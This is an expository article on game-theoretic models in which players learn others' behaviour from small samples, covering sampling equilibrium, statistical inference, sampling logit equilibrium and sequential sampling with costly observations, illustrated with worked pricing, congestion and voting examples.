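# Learning by sampling in games: market research, reviews, polls and past auction data

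## Why players need data about one another

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which one person's result depends on what other people do. Game theorists have a well-developed account of how people should act once they know how others behave, but a much less developed one of how they learn this. Models of learning by sampling partly fill this gap. In these models, each person observes a limited number of other people's actions, uses them to estimate how people in general behave, and acts on the estimate. That action then becomes part of the data from which the next person samples.

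Players acquire information about one another in ordinary situations. A seller with a new product surveys some consumers before setting the price. A shopper reads reviews. A voter asks around to learn how others mean to vote, or follows the candidates' statements on a few issues to work out what they stand for. Someone who bids in online auctions once every few years looks up past auctions first. *Sequential Sampling Equilibrium* (Gonçalves, 2020) lists similar examples.

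The seller, the voter and the bidder each want to know a distribution: the share of consumers who would buy at a given price, the share of votes going to each candidate, or how rivals' bids are usually spread. The shopper wants to know a product's quality, which depends on the seller's choices, and learns about it from earlier buyers' reviews. None of them can fully observe what they want to know, but they can't safely ignore it, because the best price, vote, bid or purchase depends on what others do.

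### A game and its equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player from every combination of actions. Take a seller who can charge a high price or a low one, and a shopper who can buy at once or compare prices first. Comparing takes the shopper some effort but always leads her to a low price. She then buys from the seller if his price is low and elsewhere if it is high. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the seller's first in each cell.

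| | Shopper buys at once | Shopper compares first |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges the high price | 4, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Seller charges the low price | 2, 4 | 2, 3 |

An action is a best response if no other action would give the player a higher payoff, given what the other player does. If the seller charges the high price, the shopper's best response is to compare, which gives her 3 instead of 0. If the shopper compares, the seller's best response is to charge the low price. But if the price is low, the shopper's best response is to buy at once, and if she buys at once, the seller's best response is to charge the high price. So for any pair of fixed actions, one player would do better by switching.

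Players can also use a mixed strategy, which gives each action a probability. Suppose the seller charges the high price with probability p. Buying at once then gives the shopper 4(1 − p) on average, while comparing gives her 3 whatever the price, so she is indifferent when p = 1/4. Suppose the shopper buys at once with probability q. The high price then earns the seller 4q on average and the low price earns him 2, so he is indifferent when q = 1/2. When p = 1/4 and q = 1/2, neither can gain by changing strategy. This is a Nash equilibrium, a profile of behaviour in which each player's choice is best given the others' actual behaviour. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one.

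The quarter in the seller's half of the equilibrium comes entirely from the shopper's payoffs. When half of the shoppers buy at once, the seller earns 2 at either price, so he has no reason to prefer one quarter to one third. Describing this market as being in Nash equilibrium assumes that shoppers have correct beliefs about how common high prices are, and that sellers have correct beliefs about how many shoppers compare. The definition does not include how they form these beliefs. Osborne and Rubinstein (2003), in *Sampling Equilibrium, with an Application to Strategic Voting*, remark that each player is implicitly taken to learn the others' equilibrium behaviour "by an unspecified process".

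*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives sufficient conditions for equilibrium, based on what players know and believe about the game and about each other's rationality, actions, knowledge and beliefs. A shopper who has never seen the seller's accounts may not know enough to meet them. Players could tell each other their preferences, but Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein proved that no method is guaranteed to find even an approximate equilibrium unless players share virtually everything about those preferences. Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* gives the example of 100 people with two choices each. The game has 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes, and each person would have to report a preference over all of them. The proof concerns the worst cases, and many games are far easier, but it rules out any general assurance that players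 will reach equilibrium quickly.

Players can also learn from experience, as Nash recognized in his 1950 doctoral thesis, which offers two interpretations of equilibrium. In the one he called "rationalistic and idealizing", perfectly informed and rational players work out the solution to a game that they play once. In the other, the mass-action interpretation, players need not know the structure of the game or reason in any complicated way. They only "accumulate empirical information on the relative advantages of the various pure strategies", where a pure strategy is a single action played for certain.

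Nash supposed that each position in the game has a large population, here one of sellers and one of shoppers, and that chance draws one member from each to play. Each action has a stable frequency in its population, so a population in which a quarter of sellers always charge the high price is formally the same as one seller who charges it with probability 1/4. Participants learn from experience the average payoff of every action open to them, and then use only the best ones. Only best responses are therefore played, which is the condition for equilibrium. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) presented the equilibrium concept without this interpretation, which remained little known until theorists drew attention to it decades later. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) quotes it at length.

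Nash's argument depends on participants learning the exact average payoff of each strategy against the actual population. A shopkeeper with twenty years in the same shop may come close to that, but a seller launching a product or an occasional bidder does not. Models of sampling keep Nash's populations but assume that participants learn from only a handful of observations.

### Hard and soft information

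Osborne and Rubinstein wanted to describe players who act on what they have seen, but they found that game theorists had no convenient way to do so. The difficulty is separating hard information, which a player perceives, from soft information, which he infers from knowing the game and assuming the other players are rational. A shopper who notes down five prices has hard information. If she instead solves the table above and concludes that a quarter of sellers charge the high price, she has soft information, which she could get without entering a shop.

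In a simultaneous game, everyone chooses before seeing anyone else's choice, so a player's expectations about the others cannot be based on observing what they chose. An extensive game allows observation because it specifies the order of moves and what each player has seen when his turn comes. But the modeller must then fix that order exactly. For voters who ask their neighbours, for example, the model must specify which neighbour each voter asked, on which day, and whom that neighbour had asked before. Osborne and Rubinstein wanted to avoid this. They also wanted to exclude players who calculate how their own choice will influence the people who observe it later, reasoning they associate with models of herding. So they left out the order of events and required only a steady state, a distribution of behaviour that stays the same when new players learn from it and join in. They then applied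 the idea to voters who each ask two or three others.

Hard information can be wrong. A small sample can mislead by chance, and Osborne and Rubinstein concede that the people a voter can ask tend to share his views. Each player in their model ignores chance and treats his sample as the true distribution in the population, which is what they mean by calling him boundedly rational. But such a player needs to know very little besides his own payoffs. The more sophisticated players in Gonçalves's model also don't need to know the others' payoffs or whether the others are rational.

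In *Statistical Inference in Games*, Salant and Cherry (2020) separate an informational constraint, that players see the actions of only a few others, from a cognitive one, that they use only these data and statistical inference. Behaviour differs from Nash equilibrium only when both constraints hold. Otherwise, players could learn the true distribution of actions, either by seeing everyone's actions or by investigating how the others make decisions and calculating it.

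Economists also call evidence "hard" when an outsider can check it. Honryo (2012), in *Essays on Communication in Game Theory*, describes a sender who holds a fixed number of pieces of "hard evidence" about a proposal and reveals them one at a time. This usage draws on two papers from 1981. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers sellers whose statements a third party can verify after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond or the number of oranges in a box, unlike a promise that a product will make the buyer happy, which nobody else can test. In Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman may conceal data about his product but cannot misreport them, because a demonstration would expose him or the law forbids it.

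The two senses of "hard" overlap but are not the same. An anonymous review reading "it made me happy" is hard information for the shopper because she has read it, but it proves nothing. In Grossman's example, a box holds between zero and a hundred apples, and the seller doesn't label it with a number. A rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". This conclusion is soft information because the buyer sees only a blank label and deduces the rest from the seller's motives, even though anyone could check it by opening the box. Below, "hard" has Osborne and Rubinstein's meaning, and evidence that others can check is called "verifiable".

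### Sampling from the world and from memory

Gonçalves allows two interpretations of sampling. In the literal one, a player gathers hard information, such as data, expert opinions and reviews. In the introspective one, he recalls how people behaved in similar situations, one instance after another, and stops when further thought no longer seems worth the effort. Gonçalves draws here on cognitive science, where researchers have long used models of step-by-step sampling to explain how long people take to decide.

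Salant and Cherry also interpret their model in terms of memory. A player has been in the situation before and stored how people behaved, but his memory decays, and he can retrieve only a few imperfect signals. Nash equilibrium then corresponds to perfect recall. Salant and Cherry acknowledge that their model requires independent observations and that successive memories may well not be independent, but they cite psychological experiments that partially support the independence assumption.

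How the theory can be tested depends on whether sampling means thinking or collecting data. An experimenter can observe how long a player thinks but has to infer what he recalled, whereas she can record or control every observation in the data he collects. The seller, shopper, voter and bidder all collect data, so "sampling" has that meaning from here on.

### What a model has to specify

Any model of this kind needs four ingredients, and the models differ mainly in how they fill them in.

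- What the player samples. Usually it is other players' actions. In an earlier model of Osborne and Rubinstein's, from 1998, a player instead tries each of his own actions and notes what it pays. Gonçalves also allows signals that reflect the others' behaviour only imperfectly.
- How many observations he takes. The modeller may fix the number in advance, or let the player pay for each observation and decide when to stop.
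- How he interprets them. He may take the sample share at face value or combine it with what he believed beforehand. Salant and Cherry call the rule that turns a sample into an estimate an inference procedure. They require of it that, with the number of observations held fixed, seeing more people take an action must shift the estimate towards more people taking it.
- How samples and behaviour fit together. Players draw their samples from the distribution of actions, respond to what they find, and so generate a distribution of actions. In equilibrium it must be the same distribution.

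Interpretation is easy to overlook, and the shopper shows how much hangs on it. Suppose a share p of sellers charge the high price and she looks up k prices at random. The number s of high prices that she finds follows the binomial distribution:

P(s) = [k! / (s!(k − s)!)] × pˢ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ˢ

With more than two possible actions, the multinomial distribution replaces the binomial. In both cases the sample share is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of p that makes the observed sample most probable. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) notes this for the general case.

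A Bayesian shopper instead starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ for positive numbers a and b, and whose mean is a/(a + b). Using Bayes' rule, she multiplies this density by the probability of her sample. The product is proportional to pᵃ⁺ˢ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁺ᵏ⁻ˢ⁻¹, so her new belief, the posterior, is also a Beta distribution, with the sample counts s and k − s added to a and b. Its mean is (a + s)/(a + b + k). The sum a + b measures the weight of the prior in units of observations. A uniform prior, which treats all values of p as equally likely, has a = b = 1 and weighs as much as two observations, one of a high price and one of a low price.

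Suppose a shopper looks up five prices and finds one high. If she takes the sample at face value, she estimates the share of high prices at 1/5. Buying at once is then worth 4 × 4/5 = 3.2 to her, more than the 3 she gets from comparing prices, so she buys. If she instead starts from a uniform prior, her estimate is (1 + 1)/(2 + 5) = 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Her payoff is linear in the share of high prices, so only the mean of her belief matters, and buying at once is now worth about 2.86. She therefore compares. If she had found 20 high prices out of 100, the same sample share, the Bayesian estimate would be 21/102, about 21 per cent, and she would buy at once with either method.

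Suppose the true share of high prices is 1/4, as in the Nash equilibrium, and every shopper looks up five prices. She finds no high price with probability 0.24 and exactly one with probability 0.40. Shoppers who take their samples at face value buy at once in both cases, so about 63 per cent of them do. Shoppers with a uniform prior buy at once only if they find no high price, so about 24 per cent do. In equilibrium, 50 per cent must buy at once. If shoppers take their samples at face value, a seller earns about 2.5 from the high price and 2 from the low one, so the share of high prices will rise above 1/4. If shoppers have a uniform prior, he earns only about 0.95 from the high price, so the share will fall.

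## Acting on a fixed number of observations

If every shopper looks up five prices and takes her sample at face value, the Nash shares are not a steady state, because too many shoppers buy at once. To find the steady state, we also have to model how sellers learn. Suppose each new seller observes how five shoppers behaved and also takes his sample at face value.

1. At the start, a share p of sellers charge the high price and a share q of shoppers buy at once.
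2. Each new shopper sees five prices at random, and each new seller sees five shoppers at random.
3. Each newcomer turns the sample into an estimate, here simply the sample share.
4. Each chooses a best response to the estimate. The shopper buys at once if she has found at most one high price, because 1/5 is below her indifference point of 1/4 and 2/5 is above it. The seller charges the high price if at least three of his five shoppers bought at once.
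5. The newcomers' choices produce a new pair of shares.

Setting the new shares equal to the old ones gives, by the binomial formula, two equations:

q = (1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴

p = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

With five observations each, the only solution is p ≈ 0.35 and q ≈ 0.42, compared with 0.25 and 0.50 in Nash equilibrium. With one observation each, both shares are 1/2. With three, they are about 0.29 and 0.36, so p, the share of high prices, is closer to Nash equilibrium than with five. Small samples are coarse, so a shopper who sees three prices tolerates no high price among them, while a shopper who sees five tolerates one.

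Given his sample, each newcomer in this market strictly prefers the action he takes, whereas the players in the Nash equilibrium are indifferent. The population mixes only because samples differ.

### The general definition and why an equilibrium exists

Osborne and Rubinstein's 2003 model has a finite set of actions and a finite set of types, each making up a given proportion of the population. Every player observes k others, and each type has a response function that assigns an action to every possible sample result. A profile p gives the frequency pᵢ(a) with which each type i takes each action a, and so determines how likely each sample and each response is. The profile is a sampling equilibrium if, for every type i and action a, the probability that type i responds to a random sample with action a equals pᵢ(a).

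Osborne and Rubinstein use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that an equilibrium always exists. By this theorem, a continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set into itself maps at least one point to itself. Here the set consists of all profiles, and the function maps each profile to the frequencies of the responses it generates. These frequencies are sums of products of the original shares, as in the two equations above, so the function is continuous. A profile that it maps to itself is a sampling equilibrium.

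The argument holds for any fixed response to each sample, even one that is not optimal or sensible. If sellers instead best respond to the exact distribution, they all switch price when q passes 1/2, so their response is not continuous. Sampling smooths out this jump because, near q = 1/2, some sellers draw samples above one half and others below it.

### Trying one's own actions

To respond to an estimate of what others do, a player must know how their actions affect his payoff. Someone who has just moved to a town may not know how other drivers affect his trip to work, but he can try each route once and keep the best. *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998) models this procedure, in which each player needs to know only his own set of actions.

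In an S(1) equilibrium, a player tries each action once, each time against a randomly drawn opponent, and adopts the one with the highest payoff, breaking ties at random. The share of the population taking each action must equal the probability that a player adopts it this way. In an S(k) equilibrium, the player tries each action k times and compares total payoffs. Brouwer's theorem again guarantees that an equilibrium exists.

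One of their examples has two players with the same payoffs:

| | Opponent plays a | Opponent plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays a | 2 | 4 |
| Player plays b | 3 | 1 |

Let α be the share of players who play a. A player who tries a meets an opponent playing b with probability 1 − α and gets 4, more than b can ever yield. With probability α the opponent plays a and the player gets 2, which beats b only if the separate trial of b is against an opponent playing b and yields 1. Action a therefore wins with probability (1 − α) + α(1 − α). In equilibrium this probability equals α, so α² + α = 1 and α ≈ 0.62. The Nash equilibrium share is 3/4. If the players knew the table and each observed one other player, those who saw a would play b and those who saw b would play a, so the share would be 1/2.

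*Sampling actions* and *sampling payoffs* therefore lead to different results in the same game. According to *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021), action sampling fits players who know the payoffs but not how the others behave, while payoff sampling fits players who don't know the payoffs or get no feedback on the others' actions. The shopper who reads prices is in the first situation, and the new driver is in the second.

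A player who samples payoffs tries his actions against different opponents, so an action can seem better only because the opponent it was tried against played more favourably. He may therefore choose a strictly dominated action, one that gives a lower payoff than some alternative whatever the opponent does. In Osborne and Rubinstein's example, two people own two books each, value their own books at 1 and the other's at 3, and decide how many to give away. Keeping both is always better. But if a player gets 6 when he and his partner both give two books, and only 2 when he keeps both and his partner gives nothing, giving both seems better to him. Besides the equilibrium in which nobody gives, there is an S(1) equilibrium in which about 28 per cent of people give one book and 20 per cent give two. A player who responds optimally to a sample of others' actions never chooses a strictly dominated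 action, because it is not a best response to any estimate of their play.

More sampling can also make everyone worse off. Suppose both actions pay 0 against an opponent who plays "top", while against one who plays "bottom", top pays 2 and bottom pays 1. In the S(1) equilibrium about 59 per cent play top, and the average payoff is about 0.66. As the number of trials grows, players learn that top is never worse and sometimes better, so the share playing it approaches 100 per cent and the average payoff approaches 0.

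### From a sample to an estimate

In both models, players take their samples at face value. Salant and Cherry kept the sampling of actions but let the inference procedure vary. They call their equilibrium concept sampling equilibrium with statistical inference, or SESI. In their main model, each member of a very large population decides whether to take an action, such as driving to work. A player who takes the action gets a payoff of θ − f(α), where θ is his personal benefit, α is the share of players who take the action, and f is a cost that rises with α. A player who doesn't take it gets 0. Across players, θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

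Each player observes k others and finds that a share z of them took the action. His inference procedure turns this result into a probability distribution over the possible values of α. He then calculates the average of f over that distribution, and takes the action if θ is at least as large. A SESI is a share α that reproduces itself when everyone does this. Salant and Cherry consider several inference procedures:

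- Maximum likelihood puts all the weight on α = z.
- Bayesian updating combines the sample with a prior.
- Beta estimation is for a player who starts out completely ignorant. If everyone in his sample did the same thing, he concludes that everyone in the population does. Otherwise his estimate is a Beta distribution with parameters zk and (1 − z)k, the sample counts with nothing added for a prior. Its mean is z and its variance z(1 − z)/(k + 1), so unlike maximum likelihood it leaves the player uncertain.

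In their example, f(α) = α⁴. The cost is tiny until most people act: 1/16 when half of them do and 1 when all do. Suppose players use maximum likelihood and observe one other person each. With probability 1 − α, a player sees someone who did not act. He infers that nobody does, expects a cost of 0, and acts whatever his θ. With probability α, he sees someone who acted, expects a cost of 1, and stays out. So the share who act is 1 − α, and in equilibrium

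α = 1 − α, which gives α = 1/2.

With two observations, there are three possible samples. Two non-actors, with probability (1 − α)², lead everyone who sees them to act. Two actors, with probability α², lead everyone who sees them to stay out. One of each, with probability 2α(1 − α), leads to an estimate of 1/2 and an expected cost of 1/16, so the one player in sixteen with θ below 1/16 stays out. The share who stay out must equal 1 − α:

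1 − α = 2α(1 − α) × 1/16 + α²

This simplifies to 7α² + 9α − 8 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is α ≈ 0.60. With three observations, the same reasoning gives a cubic equation and α ≈ 0.64. In Nash equilibrium, everyone knows α, and those with θ below α⁴ stay out, so 1 − α = α⁴ and α ≈ 0.72.

With one observation, Beta estimation gives the same equation as maximum likelihood, because a sample of one is always unanimous. With two observations, a player who sees one of each regards all values of α as equally likely. The average of α⁴ between 0 and 1 is 1/5, so he expects a cost of 1/5 instead of the 1/16 he would expect under maximum likelihood. Replacing 1/16 with 1/5 in the equation gives α ≈ 0.57.

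### Why the curvature of the cost matters

All these shares are below the Nash share of 0.72, and they rise towards it as the samples grow. This happens because the cost, α⁴, is convex, which means that it rises faster and faster. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function's values is at least as large as its value at the average. Suppose the true share is 1/2, and half of the players think that nobody acts while the other half think that everybody does. Their estimates are correct on average, but the costs they expect average 1/2, while the true cost is 1/16.

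Salant and Cherry turn this into a general result by using Bernstein polynomials. The Bernstein polynomial of order k of a function v is

Bₖ(x; v) = Σⱼ [k! / (j!(k − j)!)] × xʲ(1 − x)ᵏ⁻ʲ × v(j/k),

where j runs from 0 to k. It is the average of v(j/k) when j is the number of successes in k independent draws, each with probability x. Let Fₖ(z) be the cost that a player expects after finding a share z in his sample. Since θ is uniform, a share Fₖ(z) of the players with that sample stay out. A SESI therefore solves

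1 − α = Bₖ(α; Fₖ),

whereas the Nash share solves 1 − α = f(α). In the first equation, the left side falls from 1 to 0 as α goes from 0 to 1. The right side rises, because players who see more people acting expect higher costs. The two sides meet exactly once, so there is one SESI for every sample size and every inference procedure. This holds for any increasing cost, convex or not.

To compare the SESI with Nash equilibrium, Salant and Cherry assume that the procedure is unbiased, meaning that the mean of the estimate always equals the sample share. Maximum likelihood and Beta estimation both satisfy this. Jensen's inequality then applies twice. Each player's estimate may be spread around his sample share z, so he expects a cost of at least f(z). The sample shares are spread around α, so the average of f(z) across players is at least f(α). The curve Bₖ(α; Fₖ) therefore lies above f(α) and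 meets the falling line 1 − α further to the left, so fewer people act than in Nash equilibrium.

A larger sample reduces the gap. If someone with k + 1 observations discards one at random, his sample share stays the same on average but becomes more variable. By Jensen's inequality, the extra variability raises the average expected cost. So expected costs are higher on average with k observations than with k + 1, and a smaller share of people act. For procedures other than maximum likelihood, the result also requires that the estimate become less spread out as the sample grows and that the expected cost remain a convex function of the sample share. Beta estimation meets both conditions.

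If the cost is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly, Jensen's inequality reverses, so the SESI share is above the Nash share and falls towards it as k grows. With a linear cost, errors cancel out, and the two shares coincide at every sample size. But different people may act in the two equilibria. Suppose that f(α) = α and everyone observes one other player. Half of the players act, as in Nash equilibrium, but they are a random half instead of the half with the highest benefits. At a cost of 1/2, they gain 0 on average, compared with 1/4 for those who act in Nash equilibrium.

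The condition that the procedure is unbiased also matters. Suppose players in the α⁴ example start from a uniform prior and make one observation. A player who sees a non-actor expects a cost of 1/15, and one who sees an actor expects 1/3. The equilibrium share is 14/19, or about 0.74, slightly above the Nash share. The prior pulls estimates of the share towards one half, which is below the true share, and on average this lowers the expected cost by more than the convexity raises it. Whether sampling leads to less or more activity than in the Nash equilibrium can depend on the prior as well as on the shape of the cost.

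The SESI share can be far from the Nash share. If the cost is αⁿ and everyone observes one other player, the SESI share is 1/2 for every n, while the Nash share approaches 1 as n grows. Salant and Cherry also apply their model to a labour market in which workers sample firms and firms sample workers before deciding whether to search. A friction μ between 0 and 1 limits how many matches occur. If workers and firms matter equally for matching, employment is μ² in Nash equilibrium and μ³ when each side makes one observation of the other, so sampling halves employment when μ = 1/2.

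A function can be convex in one part and concave in another, as when the benefit of joining a network rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as more people join. The market can then have three Nash equilibria, with few, some or many users. If everyone observes one other person, only the benefits with no users and with all users enter the calculation. The Bernstein polynomial is then a straight line between these two values, and only one equilibrium remains. With larger samples there can again be up to three.

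### Adding noise to the choice

Sampling players may also make mistakes when they choose. Minoru Osawa's *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* combines sampling with the logit rule, under which better actions are more likely but a player does not always choose the best one. The player observes k others, calculates each action's payoff as if the sample showed the true distribution of actions, and chooses action i with probability proportional to exp(Fᵢ/η), where Fᵢ is the calculated payoff and η is the amount of noise. A sampling logit equilibrium is a distribution of actions that stays the same when everyone follows this rule, and one exists by Brouwer's theorem. As η shrinks, the rule approaches an exact best response to the sample, as in Osborne and Rubinstein's 2003 model. As k grows with η fixed, it approaches the ordinary logit rule, in which players know the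 true distribution.

Osawa shows that when samples are large, players behave approximately as if they knew the true distribution but their payoffs were slightly changed by two premiums.

The *variance premium* favours actions whose payoffs, relative to the others, vary more from sample to sample. It arises because the exponential function is convex, so an error upwards raises an action's weight by more than an equal error downwards lowers it. Suppose that η = 1 and one of two actions pays 1 less than the other. A player who knows this chooses the worse action with probability 0.27. If sampling error makes the gap look like 0 half the time and 2 the other half, he chooses it with probability 0.50 or 0.12, which averages 0.31. In games with two actions and linear payoffs, the variance premium always favours the action that is actually worse.

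The *curvature premium* comes from the payoffs themselves, and is the Jensen effect in Salant and Cherry's model. Osawa's example is a congestion game in which route 1 costs x₁ and route 2 costs 2x₂², where x₁ and x₂ are the shares of people using each route. In Nash equilibrium, half of the people use each route and both routes cost 1/2. A player who observes ten others at that point estimates the cost of route 1 correctly on average, but his estimates for route 2 average 0.55. People therefore avoid route 2 more than its true cost warrants.

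For a fixed η, both premiums shrink in proportion to 1/k. When η is small, the variance premium is usually larger, because its effect on choice probabilities grows with 1/η², while the curvature premium's effect grows with 1/η. The approximation requires sampling error to be small relative to the noise in choice, so kη² must be large. If η = 0.1, k must be in the hundreds. The approximation is unreliable for players who choose with little noise after only a few observations.

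Osawa has exact results for small samples. With one observation, every game he considers has a single sampling logit equilibrium, whatever the noise. In one of his coordination games, two people get 2 each if both choose technology 1, 1 each if both choose technology 2, and nothing if they choose differently. Its Nash equilibria are that everyone uses 1, that everyone uses 2, and that a third of people use 1. With up to three observations, there is only one sampling logit equilibrium, and it approaches everyone using technology 1 as the noise disappears. A single user of technology 1 in a sample of three suggests a share of 1/3, which makes it as attractive as technology 2. In a sample of four, one user does not make it as attractive, and with little noise there are again three equilibria.

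### The assumptions and their defence

The observations must be a random sample of the population whose behaviour the player wants to predict. Osborne and Rubinstein justify this assumption by appealing to a steady state in which newcomers sample existing players. Sethi, in *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, models this process explicitly for payoff sampling. Salant and Cherry do the same for SESI. In their model, newcomers replace a fraction of the players each period and sample the previous period's actions. Behaviour converges to the SESI under a condition on that fraction.

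The steady state explains why a newcomer samples the right population, but not why his sample would be random. Suppose that in the α⁴ example, people who act are twice as easy to notice as people who don't, as drivers may be. A player with one observation then sees someone who acts with probability 2α/(1 + α), and the equilibrium share falls from 0.50 to 0.41. Osborne and Rubinstein note that their framework could accommodate biased samples, but the model doesn't determine the size of the bias. Salant and Cherry leave correlated observations to future research. If players sample payoffs from other people's experience instead of their own trials, they may also have no data on some actions because nobody has tried them.

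The neglect of sampling error has the best evidence behind it. Danenberg and Spiegler (2025), in *A Representative-Sampling Model of Stochastic Choice*, call this reasoning "naive frequentist" and connect it with the "law of small numbers", Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1971 name for people's tendency to treat small samples as perfectly representative. Danenberg and Spiegler also cite later experiments, and studies of how shoppers respond to online reviews, in which people took averages at face value and gave too little weight to the number of observations. This is a weaker error than ignoring sample size, but Salant and Cherry's results suggest that the difference often matters little, since the direction of the effect is the same for every unbiased procedure. The players with a uniform prior are a counterexample, and their only statistical error is starting from a prior that is wrong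 about this population.

The assumption that players never reason about one another is harder to defend. For payoff sampling, Osborne and Rubinstein argue that someone who doesn't know how his payoffs depend on other people's actions has no sensible alternative to trying things out. That is convincing for the new driver, but less so for players who can see the whole game. In the centipede game, two players take turns either to stop or to continue, and each would rather stop now than have the other stop at the next turn. In the only Nash equilibrium outcome, the first player stops immediately, a well-known paradox because both would do better if the game went on for a few turns. In S(1) equilibria, the probability of stopping immediately instead goes to zero as the game gets longer. But Osborne and Rubinstein conclude that the equilibrium makes sense here only if both players fail to understand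 the structure of the game, because the second player must overlook that her choice matters only if the first player has continued.

In the α⁴ example, half of the players act when each has one observation. The true cost is therefore 1/16, and acting would benefit fifteen players in sixteen. Half of those players still stay out because they happened to see someone who acted. The average payoff is about 0.22, while a single player who worked out the true share could expect about 0.44 if everyone else carried on as before.

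He could gain much of this without reasoning, since a second observation raises his expected payoff to about 0.33. This raises the question of why he stops at one. The models with a fixed sample take k as given, and Osawa takes the noise as given too. The justification in the 1998 paper is that k measures how thoroughly players think, so varying it shows how the outcome depends on their sophistication. Salant and Cherry mention limits on time and on access to information, and allow the sample size to differ between players. The SESI is then still unique and, with a convex cost and an unbiased procedure, still below the Nash share. In Danenberg and Spiegler's model, the number of observations of each alternative depends on its popularity, but the total remains fixed.

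Models with a fixed number of observations don't explain why a player would refuse a second observation that raised his payoff by half and cost him almost nothing. He should take it if it costs 0.05 but not if it costs 0.20. Gonçalves assigns a cost to every observation and lets players decide when to stop.

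## Deciding when to stop sampling

Statisticians asked when to stop collecting data well before game theorists did. During the Second World War, Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis were analysts in the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. Coleman recounts in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* how a decision problem they encountered there led Abraham Wald to invent sequential analysis. In a sequential test, the statistician decides after each observation whether to collect another, instead of fixing the number of observations in advance as in a conventional test.

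To choose between two hypotheses, Wald used the sequential probability ratio test. After each observation, the statistician divides the probability of the data under the first hypothesis by their probability under the second. She keeps sampling while this ratio stays between two limits, accepts the first hypothesis if the ratio crosses the upper limit, and accepts the second if it crosses the lower one. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error probabilities as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

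Wald stated the problem more generally in *Foundations of a General Theory of Sequential Decision Functions* (Econometrica, 1947). A statistician must choose an action, and her loss depends on the action and on an unknown state of nature. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, characterized the best procedure when she can either act or pay to continue sampling at each stage. They worked backwards, a method that, according to QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem*, anticipated the dynamic programming that Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. Suppose the statistician can take at most ten observations. After the tenth she can only act, so her expected loss is easy to find. After the ninth, she compares acting now with paying for the tenth, and so on back to the start.

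Another observation is worth buying if the expected improvement in the decision, including the value of being able to sample further, exceeds its cost. The shopper from the first section gets 4(1 − p) on average from buying at once and 3 from comparing prices, where p is the share of high prices. With a uniform prior she estimates p at 1/2, so she compares. One observation cannot change her choice, because even after a low price she estimates p at 1/3, and buying at once is worth only 2.67.

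But suppose she plans to look up prices until she finds a high one or has seen four low ones. Four low prices, which she expects with probability 1/5, would bring her estimate of p to 1/6 and make buying at once worth 3.33, a gain of 0.33. The plan's expected gain is therefore 0.067. It takes 2.08 observations on average, so at 0.02 each its expected cost is 0.042. So she should start looking, even though the first price alone cannot change her mind.

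### Players who pay for each observation

Gonçalves replaces Wald's unknown state of nature with the unknown behaviour of the other players. His model has these parts:

1. Each player has a prior over the possible distributions of the others' actions. It has full support, which means that it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every possible distribution. The uniform prior over the share of high prices is an example.
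2. Before acting, she can buy observations one at a time, each at a cost c > 0. Each observation is a random draw from the others' actual behaviour, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule.
3. After each observation she stops or continues, whichever she expects to be worth more.
4. When she stops, she takes the action with the highest expected payoff under her posterior.

Let v(μ) be the expected payoff of the best action for a player whose current belief is μ, and let V(μ) be the value of her position when she can also sample. Then

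V(μ) = max{ v(μ), E[V(μ | y)] − c },

where y is the next observation, μ | y is her belief after seeing it, and E is the average over the values of y that she considers possible. The first term is the value of stopping and the second is the value of continuing. Her stopping rule is to stop as soon as the two sides V(μ) and v(μ) are equal.

The stopping rule determines which sequences of observations end a player's search and what she does after each. If σ is the actual distribution of the others' actions, a sequence y₁, …, yₜ occurs with probability σ(y₁) × … × σ(yₜ). The probability that she takes action a is the sum of these probabilities over all the sequences after which she takes a. A *sequential sampling equilibrium* is a profile of action distributions in which every player's distribution results in this way from the distributions of the others.

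In this definition, a player uses her own beliefs to judge whether an observation is worth its price, but the others' actual behaviour determines what she observes. In the example at the end of the last section, a second observation raised a player's expected payoff from 0.22 to 0.33. That calculation used the true share of people who act, which the player doesn't know. In Gonçalves's model, she has to value the second observation using her beliefs after the first.

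A player who chooses when to stop sampling can update her beliefs as if the sample size had been fixed in advance. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) explains that the stopping rule multiplies the probability of the data by a factor that does not depend on the unknown quantity, so the factor cancels in Bayes' rule. For example, a player with a uniform prior who has seen one a and two b's holds the same belief whether she planned to take three observations or decided when to stop as she went along.

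Gonçalves allows the cost of an observation to vary with the number already taken, as long as it eventually stays above some positive amount. For instance, the first five observations could be free and the sixth prohibitively costly. This comes close to the fixed samples of the earlier models, except that players use Bayesian updating instead of treating the sample share as the true share.

### Why an equilibrium exists

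Gonçalves uses Brouwer's theorem to prove that an equilibrium always exists, as Osborne and Rubinstein did for samples of fixed size. The proof is harder here because a player who chooses when to stop might never stop, and the probabilities of her actions would then add up to less than 1.

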